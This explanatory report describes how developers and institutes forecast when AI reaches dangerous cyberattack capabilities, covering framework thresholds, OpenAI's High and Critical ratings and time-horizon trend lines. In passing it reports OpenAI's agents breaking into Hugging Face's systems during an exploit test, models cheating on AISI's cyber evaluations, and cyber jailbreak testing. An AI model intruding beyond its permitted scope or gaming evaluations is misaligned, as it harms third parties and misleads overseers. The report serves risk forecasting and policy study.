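# How policy institutes forecast when AI will reach dangerous cyberattack capabilities

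## What counts as a dangerous cyber capability, and who forecasts it

Governments, research institutes and AI companies try to forecast when AI systems will be able to carry out serious cyberattacks, or greatly help the people who do. They do this because precautions take time. Developers have to build and test safeguards before they release a model, and the owners of hospitals, banks and power grids have to repair or replace vulnerable software. If the ability arrives two years before the forecast date, neither group is ready. A forecast that is too early can also do harm by keeping useful tools away from the people who defend networks.

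These forecasts mostly concern large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write code as well as prose. A developer can turn such a model into an agent by connecting it to tools and giving it a goal. The agent runs a command, reads the result and picks its next step, sometimes repeating this for hours. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

### How a cyberattack proceeds

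An attack on an organisation usually runs through several stages. The attackers gather information about the target, such as what software it runs and who works there. They get into one machine, either by deceiving an employee with a false message (phishing) or through a flaw in software that faces the internet. From there they try to gain an administrator's rights (privilege escalation) and spread to other machines on the network (lateral movement) while staying hidden. Finally, they copy data, encrypt it for ransom, or wreck the systems. The whole sequence is called a "kill chain". An attacker who gets stuck at one stage often gets nothing, so an AI system that helps only with the hardest stage can matter more than one that helps a little with each.

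A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's owner never meant to allow. An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for using a vulnerability. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of skilled work, because many known flaws are hard to use reliably. When a software maker learns of a flaw, it normally issues a patch, which protects the customers who install it from that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. Even a company that installs every update is exposed to it. Malware is software written to do harm. A hardened target is a system whose owners have patched and configured it to resist attack.

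Nearly all of these skills are useful to both attackers and defenders. Someone who finds a flaw can exploit it or report it, so developers who restrict a model's cyber abilities also limit how much it can help defenders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, discusses this problem throughout *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report setting out what its members agree on.

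### Three events that forecasts run together

The forecast "AI will be able to attack a company network unaided" can mean at least three things. It may mean that a model does this in a test. It may mean that a certain kind of attacker, such as a criminal with little training, can get a model to do it to a real company. Or it may mean that companies lose more to intrusions than they otherwise would have. These events can happen at quite different times, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

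Testers can directly observe how far a model gets when it attacks a simulated company network (a cyber range). But the Frontier Model Forum notes that such ranges may contain no defenders, and that in capture-the-flag tasks, which are small puzzles with a checkable answer, testers tell the model exactly what to target. The model's training data may also have included published solutions. These flaws make the model look more capable than it is. Testers who give a model poor tools or a small computing budget, on the other hand, will underestimate it. Developers have no standard way to set these, so their scores are hard to compare.

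Whether an attacker can use a model's cyber abilities depends on things that a cyber range does not measure, above all access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as much stronger at cyber work than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, in which testers try to talk a model out of its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra may therefore be less useful to a petty criminal, even though it is more dangerous in a laboratory. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remove that protection. The attacker's skill and money also matter. A state intelligence service can supply whatever the model lacks, while a beginner may not notice when the model has made a mistake.

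Forecasting harm also requires estimating how many people will choose to attack, whether AI-assisted attacks will add to existing attacks or replace them, and how quickly defenders will use the same models to fix vulnerabilities. Losses could fall even after criminals obtain a capable model if patching speeds up enough.

The events do not always happen in order. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that during a test of exploit development, its agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most forecasts of misuse do not account for intrusions like this one, which happened without a criminal first obtaining the model.

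### How developers write thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer or government says that extra safeguards or other action are needed. Developers publish theirs in documents called frontier AI frameworks. They can also base thresholds on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on the likelihood and size of harm, which is the main concern but hard to measure well. Another option is to describe a harmful scenario and assess how far the model would help bring it about. The Frontier Model Forum found that capability thresholds are the most common type in the cyber domain, as a compromise between ease of measurement and relevance to harm.

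Its members' thresholds are mostly variations on two ideas. One is uplift for non-experts, where the model significantly enables people with limited cyber expertise to conduct sophisticated attacks. The other is autonomy, where the model carries out an entire attack without human intervention. The five members' thresholds below are shortened from the wording the Forum collected in February 2026. Each has a note on which of the three events it describes.

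| Company | What would cross the threshold | Event described |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help, beyond public research and tools, that lets a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | An attacker's new ability |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks, for example with new zero-day exploit chains, complex malware or large, hard-to-detect intrusions | A mixture of model ability and attacker's ability |
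| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to produce additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Harm |
| Meta | Automated takeover of a well-protected corporate-scale network; automated discovery and use of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch; widespread economic damage through fraud and scams | Model ability for the network and the zero-days, harm for the fraud |
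| Microsoft | At its High level, meaningful uplift that lets a low-to-medium skilled person mount highly disruptive attacks; at Critical, uplift that lets a low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities, or an expert devise new strategies against hardened targets | An attacker's new ability |

Meta's threshold about the corporate network is almost exactly the example used above, and a test could come close to showing whether a model has reached it. No test of a model alone could show whether it has reached Google DeepMind's threshold, because expected harm also depends on attackers and defenders. Two companies could therefore apply their own rules honestly to the same model and scores, and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

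OpenAI's definition is the one that has since led to public verdicts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The concern at this level is that the kinds of attacks seen today would become much more numerous.

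OpenAI's Critical level is meant for dangers with no ready precedent. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions. The first is that the model, with tools, can find zero-days "of all severity levels" and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out an entire attack on hardened targets, using a novel strategy, when given only "a high level desired goal". The company had in mind a single actor hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

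If a model is rated High, OpenAI must protect it against theft and have strong safeguards against misuse before outside release. It must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For models rated Critical, the April 2025 framework had not yet set a safeguard standard, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified one.

All these definitions depend on imprecise adjectives. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that its members have no agreed meaning for "significant" uplift, or for the "best practice" security expected of a well-protected target. It also observes that the frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out the highly skilled, well-resourced groups that could do the most harm. To judge whether a model may be near a threshold, it suggests asking whether the model is much better than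 other available resources at planning an attack, discovering a zero-day, developing complex malware, escalating privileges, or attacking a hardened target on its own. The Forum says developers should weigh several kinds of evidence together, including puzzles, ranges, probing by human experts (red-teaming), and controlled trials in which some people work with the AI and others without it. It says it remains unclear which combination of results is enough.

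Forecasting when AI will cross a cyber threshold partly means predicting what a committee will decide. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and company leadership can approve or reject its recommendations.

### Alert levels

A developer that tests a model only now and then has a further problem. The model may be below the threshold today and its successor above it before anyone runs the tests again. An alert level deals with this: it is a lower mark, and a model that reaches it sets off closer testing or early work on safeguards. How much lower depends on how fast the developer expects progress to be:

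alert level = threshold − (expected gain per month × months until the next test) − a margin for measurement error

An alert level is therefore a forecast, even if nobody publishes it as one. OpenAI's scores suggest how wrong that forecast can be. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company's models improved on capture-the-flag challenges by 49 points in three months, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Suppose a developer sets its danger line at 90% and tests every three months. If it expects ten points of progress a quarter, it sets the alert at 80% (leaving out the margin), and the November model doesn't trigger it. Another quarter at the actual pace would take the next model past the danger line without warning. The developer would have needed an alert at 41% to be safe, and few people would have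 set it there in August, when the score was 27%.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that several of its members use medium, high and critical tiers so that safeguards start well before risk becomes intolerable.

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported OpenAI's announcement on 10 December that it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach" High. This amounts to setting the alert level so low that every new model meets it. The forecast did well, since the first High rating came within two months. But hardly any outcome would have refuted "could reach", and the company gave no date or probability.

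### How OpenAI's models reached High and Critical

The first model to get the High rating was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI later called it the first model that it "treated as" High, which matches the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), where the rating is described as a precaution. The safeguards are the same either way, but a precautionary rating makes some forecasts harder to score. A developer first rated a model High in February 2026, but the date when a model first has the abilities that define High is unclear and could be that month or later.

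Six months later, OpenAI used similar wording for the next level up. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. No earlier model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated above High. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work.

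On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and published some of the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits from known vulnerabilities. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra succeeded far more often than Sol on these while producing much less text, and it also discovered and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. When experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found unknown vulnerabilities in both and combined them into working exploits.

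That is strong evidence for the part of the definition about zero-days. Whether it covers "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, since the published examples come from browsers and an operating system. In the same post, OpenAI paraphrased the threshold for general readers as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step", a weaker condition than the framework's "without human intervention". Amelia Glaese, the company's vice-president of research, also used the weaker phrase with reporters, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The post reports no attack on a whole company network. Astra received its Critical rating by meeting the zero-day condition, so the rating does not confirm a forecast of an AI that takes over a hardened company unaided.

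OpenAI's next steps also bear on how much a threshold matters. It had promised in 2025 to halt development at Critical until it had specified suitable safeguards. Instead, it held back parts of the work and continued others under tighter controls, and some of the delay was due as much to the Hugging Face intrusion as to Astra's rating. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it would revise the framework itself to connect safeguards across training and deployment. It resumed a large paused training run on 28 August. On 3 September, 27 days after the "cannot rule out" statement, OpenAI released Astra. It put the Critical rating at the top of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

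OpenAI has since given a second model, after Astra, a Critical rating. On 5 November 2026 it gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for finding and exploiting flaws, whose predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* relayed the company's figures, which were 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, and working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. If these figures hold up, they fit the words "many" and "critical systems" better than anything OpenAI published about Astra in September. Even so, strong test results may not lead to equivalent harm, because OpenAI was sending its findings to maintainers and Mozilla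 had begun to release fixes.

The definition of Critical seems to have stayed the same since April 2025. The Insider's Russian-language news report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* describes the November rating in essentially the same terms. It also gives scores on ExploitGym, the exploit-development test that OpenAI's agents were running when they broke into Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated High, scored 32.1%, while Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, both rated Critical, scored 42.4% and 48.5%. The definition of Critical doesn't include a score, so these results don't establish a threshold from which to extrapolate.

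About seven months passed between the two ratings. This is the best-documented interval of its kind, but it is a poor basis for a trend because the same company made both ratings, the first as a precaution and the second as a finding.

### Who should set the thresholds

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the tests it published and made the decision. Experts polled two years earlier had been uneasy about this sort of arrangement. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports their views on what thresholds for advanced AI should look like. The team came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and OECD.AI, the AI policy platform of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They invited 379 people, 268 from OECD.AI's expert network and the rest outside AI researchers, and 166 took part between mid-September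 and mid-October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and could skip any of them. A separate public consultation drew comments from 45 people.

Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (mean score 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They disagreed most strongly with the idea that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). They also opposed having governments set them alone, but much less strongly (−0.42).

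Respondents agreed less about what a threshold is for. One of the most divisive questions was whether developers should use capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development, a question OpenAI faced in August 2026. Private-sector respondents agreed less than the others that the limits of existing evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and assess (an average of 0.67 against 1.46). They also agreed less that a company whose model exceeds a capability threshold should notify an independent public body (0.5 against 1.33).

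The survey is a limited guide here because it covered thresholds for AI in general, not for cyberattacks specifically, and took place before any developer had announced a High cyber rating. Schuett and colleagues also never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that the questionnaire may have implied that they are. Still, these limits do not easily explain the result on outside verification. OpenAI said in August that it would have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra, which partly addresses that result, but testing a model gives outsiders less power than controlling the threshold would.

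Companies may also have an incentive to overstate risk, in addition to the usual worry that they will understate it to stay below a threshold. A Critical rating brings delay and expense, but it can also help market the product to security teams as highly capable.

### The forecasters

Several organisations outside the companies also make or collect forecasts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, tests frontier models, often before release, and tracks how quickly their cyber skills improve. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes assessments of how AI will change the cyber threat over the next few years. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which took part in the survey on thresholds, is a non-profit institute that studies how societies can manage advanced AI.

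The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, collects probability estimates from specialists and from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. SaferAI, a non-profit based in France, builds numerical models that estimate the damage an AI capability could cause. METR, a non-profit in California, measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, and Lyptus Research has applied the same kind of measurement to offensive cyber work.

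## Trend lines from the length of tasks AI can complete

Percentage scores are hard to forecast with because they stop at 100%. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores, for example, rose 49 points in 2025 and could not have risen that much again. METR avoided this problem by comparing models with human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour. The time the model itself takes does not affect its horizon.

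A horizon can keep doubling as long as researchers can find longer tasks. When they plot the horizons of successive models on a logarithmic scale against release dates, the points have tended to lie near a straight line. Forecasters can extend that line to estimate when models would reach a given horizon.

### From task times to a date

The researchers first collect tasks of very different lengths and time human experts on them. They then run each model on every task and record whether it succeeded. A model usually manages most of the short tasks and few of the long ones. The researchers summarise this with a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

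P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, θ is the model's ability, and a is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Exam designers use this kind of formula to compare students who took different exams. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, credits METR with the idea of measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human.

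A model succeeds half the time when log₂ t equals θ, and setting P to 0.8 gives the stricter horizon:

50% horizon = 2^θ

80% horizon = 2^(θ − 1.39/a)

If a is 0.7, for illustration, the 80% horizon is two doublings shorter than the 50% one, or a quarter of its length. The gap is much wider when success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a horizon means very little without its success rate. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an extreme case from outside cybersecurity in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 452* (2026). He reports that MIT researchers who studied 3,000 kinds of office task found that the leading models of late 2025 succeeded half the time on week-long tasks, but 70% of the time only on tasks of about an hour.

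The last step is to fit a straight line through the horizons of the best models:

log₂(horizon) = c + m / D

In this formula m is the release date, counted in months, and c is a constant. D is the doubling time, the number of months in which the frontier's horizon doubles. Rearranging it gives the forecast:

months to threshold = D × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

If the best model today has a horizon of one hour, a target of eight hours is three doublings away, or a year and a half at six months per doubling. Researchers have measured the present horizon and the doubling time for cyber tasks several times, but forecasters still have to choose the target themselves by deciding what length of task corresponds to a dangerous ability.

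### A spare-time study and its successor

Sean Peters, an Australian software engineer, applied METR's method to offensive cyber work in June 2025 as a self-funded hobby project. He put together 552 tasks in five sets, ranging from terminal commands that an expert types in seconds to puzzles from international capture-the-flag competitions, one of which took the first team to solve it 25 hours. Only those puzzles came with real human times. Peters estimated nearly all the other times, relying heavily on an AI model for the longer tasks because he had no professional hacking experience. Each model got one attempt per task, and on the puzzles it could use its tools at most 15 or 25 times.

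He fitted a line to seven leading models released between November 2019 and June 2025, and found that the length of tasks they could complete doubled about every five months. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks about six minutes long.

Peters rightly called this a rough research note. Developers had withdrawn many of their older models, so his trend line has no points between March 2022 and June 2024. He assigned the two oldest models a score of zero on every capture-the-flag puzzle. A small model, o4-mini, did slightly better than OpenAI's larger o3, which he attributed to chance because he had few tasks longer than ten minutes and had run each only once.

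Six minutes was also only a tenth of the horizon METR had found for software engineering around then. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the first team to solve a competition puzzle is much faster than a typical expert. Peters agreed that this could explain much of the gap, because he had used those first-solve times as a guide when estimating others. If all his human times were ten times too short, his doubling time would still be right, because the whole trend line would move up without changing slope. But his forecast dates would be wrong by 3.3 doublings, or about 17 months.

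Peters extrapolated that a six-minute horizon could reach a full week in a little over five years, but that is too long for a doubling time of five months. At that rate, it would take about four and a half years to reach 168 hours, and a little over three and a half to reach a 40-hour working week.

Peters and Jack Payne then redid the study on a larger scale. In a note on their plans, Peters said they would run each task several times, get time estimates from a security professional, and include tests based on vulnerabilities in real software, since every long task in the first study had been a competition puzzle. He also argued that "the point of horizon plots isn't to produce definitive risk verdicts" but to give policymakers something they can understand. The work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, a non-profit. In *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*,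 on the funding platform Manifund, Peters wrote that the work cost about $70,000, of which about $10,000 went to the experts.

Clark reports that *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*, published by Lyptus in 2026, used 291 tasks from seven existing or new task sets, and that ten offensive-security professionals calibrated the human completion times. Time horizons doubled every 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. The two newest frontier models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, were above both trend lines, with 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. The best recent open-weight model in the study was 5.7 months behind, or one doubling on the steeper line.

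Progress in AI explains only a small part of the increase from six minutes to three hours in eight months. At 5.7 months per doubling, horizons would have grown by a factor of about 2.6 in that time, but the two studies differ by a factor of 30. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from better data on how long tasks take people, different tasks and larger computing budgets. Horizons from separate studies therefore shouldn't go on the same chart.

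### AISI's estimates and how they fared

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the advantage of testing many models on the same private tasks. Each of its narrow cyber tasks tests a skill such as attacking a website or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest. It gives each model 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes.

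In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026 it estimated that the length at 80% success had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, added OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which were both well above either trend line. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected companies in April so that they could secure their software.

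AISI's figures allow a rough test of both estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, which is 5.5 doublings longer. Models would need about 44 months to reach that length if the horizon doubled every eight months, and about 26 months if it doubled every 4.7 months. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more on every attempt, within the same token limit.

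Six tasks are too few to establish a 12-hour horizon, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best cyber model at the time. But even if the best model could have handled tasks four times as long, the faster trend line would have put a 12-hour horizon about 16 months away. Both estimates were too slow, and the faster one was out of date within three months.

| Study | Tasks and human times | Limit per attempt | A measured horizon | Doubling time |
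|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 552 tasks, mostly AI-assisted estimates | 15 or 25 tool uses on puzzles | 6 minutes at 50% (best models) | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 tasks, calibrated by ten professionals | 2 million tokens | 3.2 hours at 50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 since 2024 |
| AISI, 2025–26 | Private suite, over a third timed and the rest estimated by experts | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 8 months in November; 4.7 in February |

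### A worked extrapolation

Forecast dates based on Lyptus's figures depend heavily on the forecaster's choices. Suppose, as an illustration, that the target is a task that takes an expert 40 hours, a working week. Lyptus did not make this forecast, and 40 hours is not anyone's official threshold. Getting from 3.1 hours to 40 takes log₂(40/3.1), or 3.7, doublings. Lyptus also measured GPT-5.3-Codex with a larger token budget, which raised its horizon to 10.5 hours and left only 1.9 doublings to reach the target. The dates below count from February 2026, when the model came out.

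| Present horizon | Doubling time | Months to a 40-hour task | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 9.8 months | 36 | February 2029 |
| 3.1 hours | 5.7 months | 21 | November 2027 |
| 10.5 hours | 9.8 months | 19 | September 2027 |
| 10.5 hours | 5.7 months | 11 | January 2027 |

So one model and one target give dates more than two years apart.

The choice of start date for the line accounts for 15 of those months when the present horizon is 3.1 hours. AISI starts its line in late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. There is good reason to leave out older models, since GPT-2, from 2019, probably has little bearing on what reasoning models will do next. But a shorter period leaves fewer points, and a researcher who picks the start after seeing the data can easily mistake a short spurt for a new trend. The results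 since then favour the later start, because even the steeper lines have turned out too shallow.

The forecast also depends on the success rate required. If the time horizon at 80% success is a quarter of the horizon at 50%, models reach 40 hours at 80% two doublings after they reach it at 50%, which adds 11 months at the faster doubling rate. It isn't obvious which success rate to use, because attackers' needs differ. A criminal trying thousands of poorly defended companies can tolerate failing half the time, but a spy with only one chance to break into a ministry needs better odds.

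The shorter end of this forecast can already be roughly checked. At 5.7 months per doubling, the formula predicts that a 3.1-hour horizon will reach 20 hours in 15 months, in May 2027, and that a 10.5-hour horizon will do so in five months, in July 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that by May 2026 Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on an undefended corporate network in six of ten attempts, and that experts would need about 20 hours for the same attack. A single task can't establish a horizon, and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for this one, but the forecast that started from 10.5 hours, the horizon measured with the larger token budget, was much closer.

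### How the computing budget changes the answer

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the jump from 3.1 to 10.5 hours came from giving the same model ten million tokens instead of two million. That is 1.8 doublings, which would take ten months of new models at Lyptus's faster rate. The Lyptus researchers concluded that they were probably still underestimating the rate of progress.

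In March 2026, AISI, working with the security firm Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. For example, if doubling the budget from two to four million tokens raised success from 40% to 45%, reaching 50% would take eight million tokens and reaching 55% would take 16 million. Each additional token helps less, but success keeps rising for a long time as the budget grows. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI reported the same pattern on simulated networks, with no sign of a plateau.

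Another AISI study, published in the summer, covered seven benchmarks, including some in software and mathematics. Larger token budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Models needed more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer, and newer models gained the most from larger budgets.

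These two findings imply that a fixed token limit makes the trend line too low and probably too flat, because it holds down results most on the longest tasks and for the newest models. If a model uses 500,000 tokens for every hour of expert work, for example, a limit of 2.5 million will stop it at tasks that take an expert about five hours, even if it could otherwise have completed fifty-hour tasks. AISI reports that raising the limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move.

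AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for its horizons because it wants to compare new models fairly with old ones, and because without the limit recent models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The limit is reasonable for tracking progress from one model to the next, but poor for estimating what an attacker could do, because exceeding it costs so little. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that when GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, broke into a hardened simulated network in AISI's tests, its median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At the same average price, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $6, and few attackers would give up on a valuable target after spending that little.

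One alternative is to let the model spend as much as a human expert would cost. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* defines its projected scores this way. This is closer to the decision an attacker faces, since a criminal choosing between a model and a hired hacker will compare prices. But it also makes testing expensive once tasks run to weeks. AISI warned in a briefing that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

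### Running out of long tasks

Researchers can locate a model's horizon only with tasks it sometimes fails, and AISI's suite has too few of these. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human timings for any of them. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. Mythos Preview never failed any of them. The suite is therefore saturated at this length, meaning that models solve nearly all the tasks and their scores no longer distinguish them.

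Mythos Preview did so well on the longest tasks, nearly saturating the suite, that AISI can be fairly sure its time horizon is long but can put hardly any upper limit on it. A horizon of 20 hours would produce much the same results on this suite as one of 200 hours. This makes it hard to work out how far the model broke from the trend, which a forecaster would need to know to draw a new line.

Lyptus's 10.5-hour figure may have the same weakness. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned online summary of the study, gives human completion times of under seven hours for even the longest tasks. If the summary is right, the researchers got 10.5 hours by extending the fitted curve past their data. The January 2027 date in the worked example would then depend on two extrapolations, one from shorter tasks to longer ones and one from past models to future ones.

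Some long tasks are also easy for a model. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, includes tasks that involve reading the record of an AI agent's work to look for sabotage. Humans need between 50 and 270 minutes for this, largely because they read slowly. Tasks like these are part of the reason the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's horizon is so wide, running from 0.8 to 62 minutes. The researchers got a narrower interval when they measured difficulty by how much reasoning an older model, o3-mini, needed for each question. But a minister would not know how hard "1,500 tokens of o3-mini's reasoning" is, and Peters argued for horizons because policymakers can understand them.

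Even measured human times are uncertain. AISI warns that other experts might have been faster or slower than the ones it timed. As with Peters's competition times, an error that affects every task equally shifts the dates but not the doubling time. An error that grows with the length of the task changes the doubling time too. If experts overestimate long tasks more than short ones, each new model will appear to have improved more than it has, and the fitted doubling time will be too short. AISI would have trouble detecting this because its longest tasks have the fewest human timings.

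Some successes may not reflect the skill a task was meant to test. Peters thought it nearly certain that many of his tasks had been in the models' training data, and AISI reported in July 2026 finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Both problems would make horizons too long, while small token budgets make them too short. No one can yet tell from the evidence how far these errors cancel out.

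### Agreement with other measures

METR's work on software tasks is a useful check on AISI's cyber estimate because it uses different tasks and human timings. METR's original paper gave a doubling time of about seven months. When AISI fitted a line to METR's more recent results, for 80% horizons since late 2024, it got 4.2 months, or four months with Mythos Preview included. AISI's own cyber estimate from February was 4.7 months. When AISI refitted the cyber line, leaving out a different model each time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the result, at least before Mythos Preview.

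As a second check, the research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, so that newer and harder tests take over where older ones have saturated. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The index doesn't measure task length, so problems with human timings can't explain why both models came out ahead of the trend.

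These checks are only partly independent, because Epoch's index includes AISI's tasks and simulated networks and some of Lyptus's results, and all the groups tested many of the same models. Peters suspected that cyber and software horizons rise together because the same things drive both, such as larger models and better training methods. If he is right, METR's trend is good evidence that AI systems are improving quickly in general, but weaker evidence about hacking in particular. The trend could still be useful to forecasters, because someone who expects general progress in AI to slow should also expect cyber horizons to grow more slowly, unless there is some reason for the two to diverge.

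The trend lines are weakest on the ability to find zero-days, which is half of the condition that led to GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating. The leap Epoch measured in Mythos Preview was mainly in developing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Epoch could not tell how much better the model was at finding new ones, because there was no unsaturated test of that skill using source code. Companies that used the model reported far more vulnerabilities than before, but they had also begun to spend far more on looking for them.

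### Why AISI gives no date

AISI says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, and it calls its fitted curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". This caution is justified, partly because the doubling time keeps changing. The thresholds that developers have published also aren't written in hours, and many of them depend on how much a model helps an attacker, whereas a horizon measures a model working alone. Using the formula to predict when AI will reach such a threshold would require showing that models with a horizon of, say, 40 hours reliably give that much help, which none of the horizon studies tried to do.

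The tasks also leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. AISI's narrow tasks are self-contained, cover only some of the skills an attacker needs, and have nobody defending the systems. The AI 2027 forecasters tried to correct for this with a separate "hacking horizon", which they adjusted using their own judgement because they thought capture-the-flag problems were much easier than average real hacking. Until someone times experts and models on the same realistic attacks, it is hard to know whether such a correction should be a factor of two or of twenty. At 4.7 months per doubling, that difference shifts the forecast by about 16 months.

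AISI still considers the overall trend robust, with the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubling in months rather than years. It bases this on the agreement between models, methods and outside data, and on the progress it has seen on simulated networks. This conclusion is much easier to defend than a forecast date, because it would hold even if every human completion time were off by a factor of two, or if any one model were dropped from the fit. Even Lyptus's slowest estimate of the doubling time is 9.8 months. A hospital deciding whether to replace its old software over the next five years doesn't need to know whether the doubling time is four months or eight, but a developer scheduling its next safety test does.

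Policy advice doesn't always keep this distinction. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that the UK government assesses capabilities to be doubling every four months. AISI's estimate was 4.7 months, and it applied to 80% success on narrow tasks with a small token budget. The rounding matters little, since it would bring the 40-hour date in the worked example forward by less than three months. Omitting the conditions matters more, because readers could easily take "capabilities" to mean the ability to break into a real, defended company.

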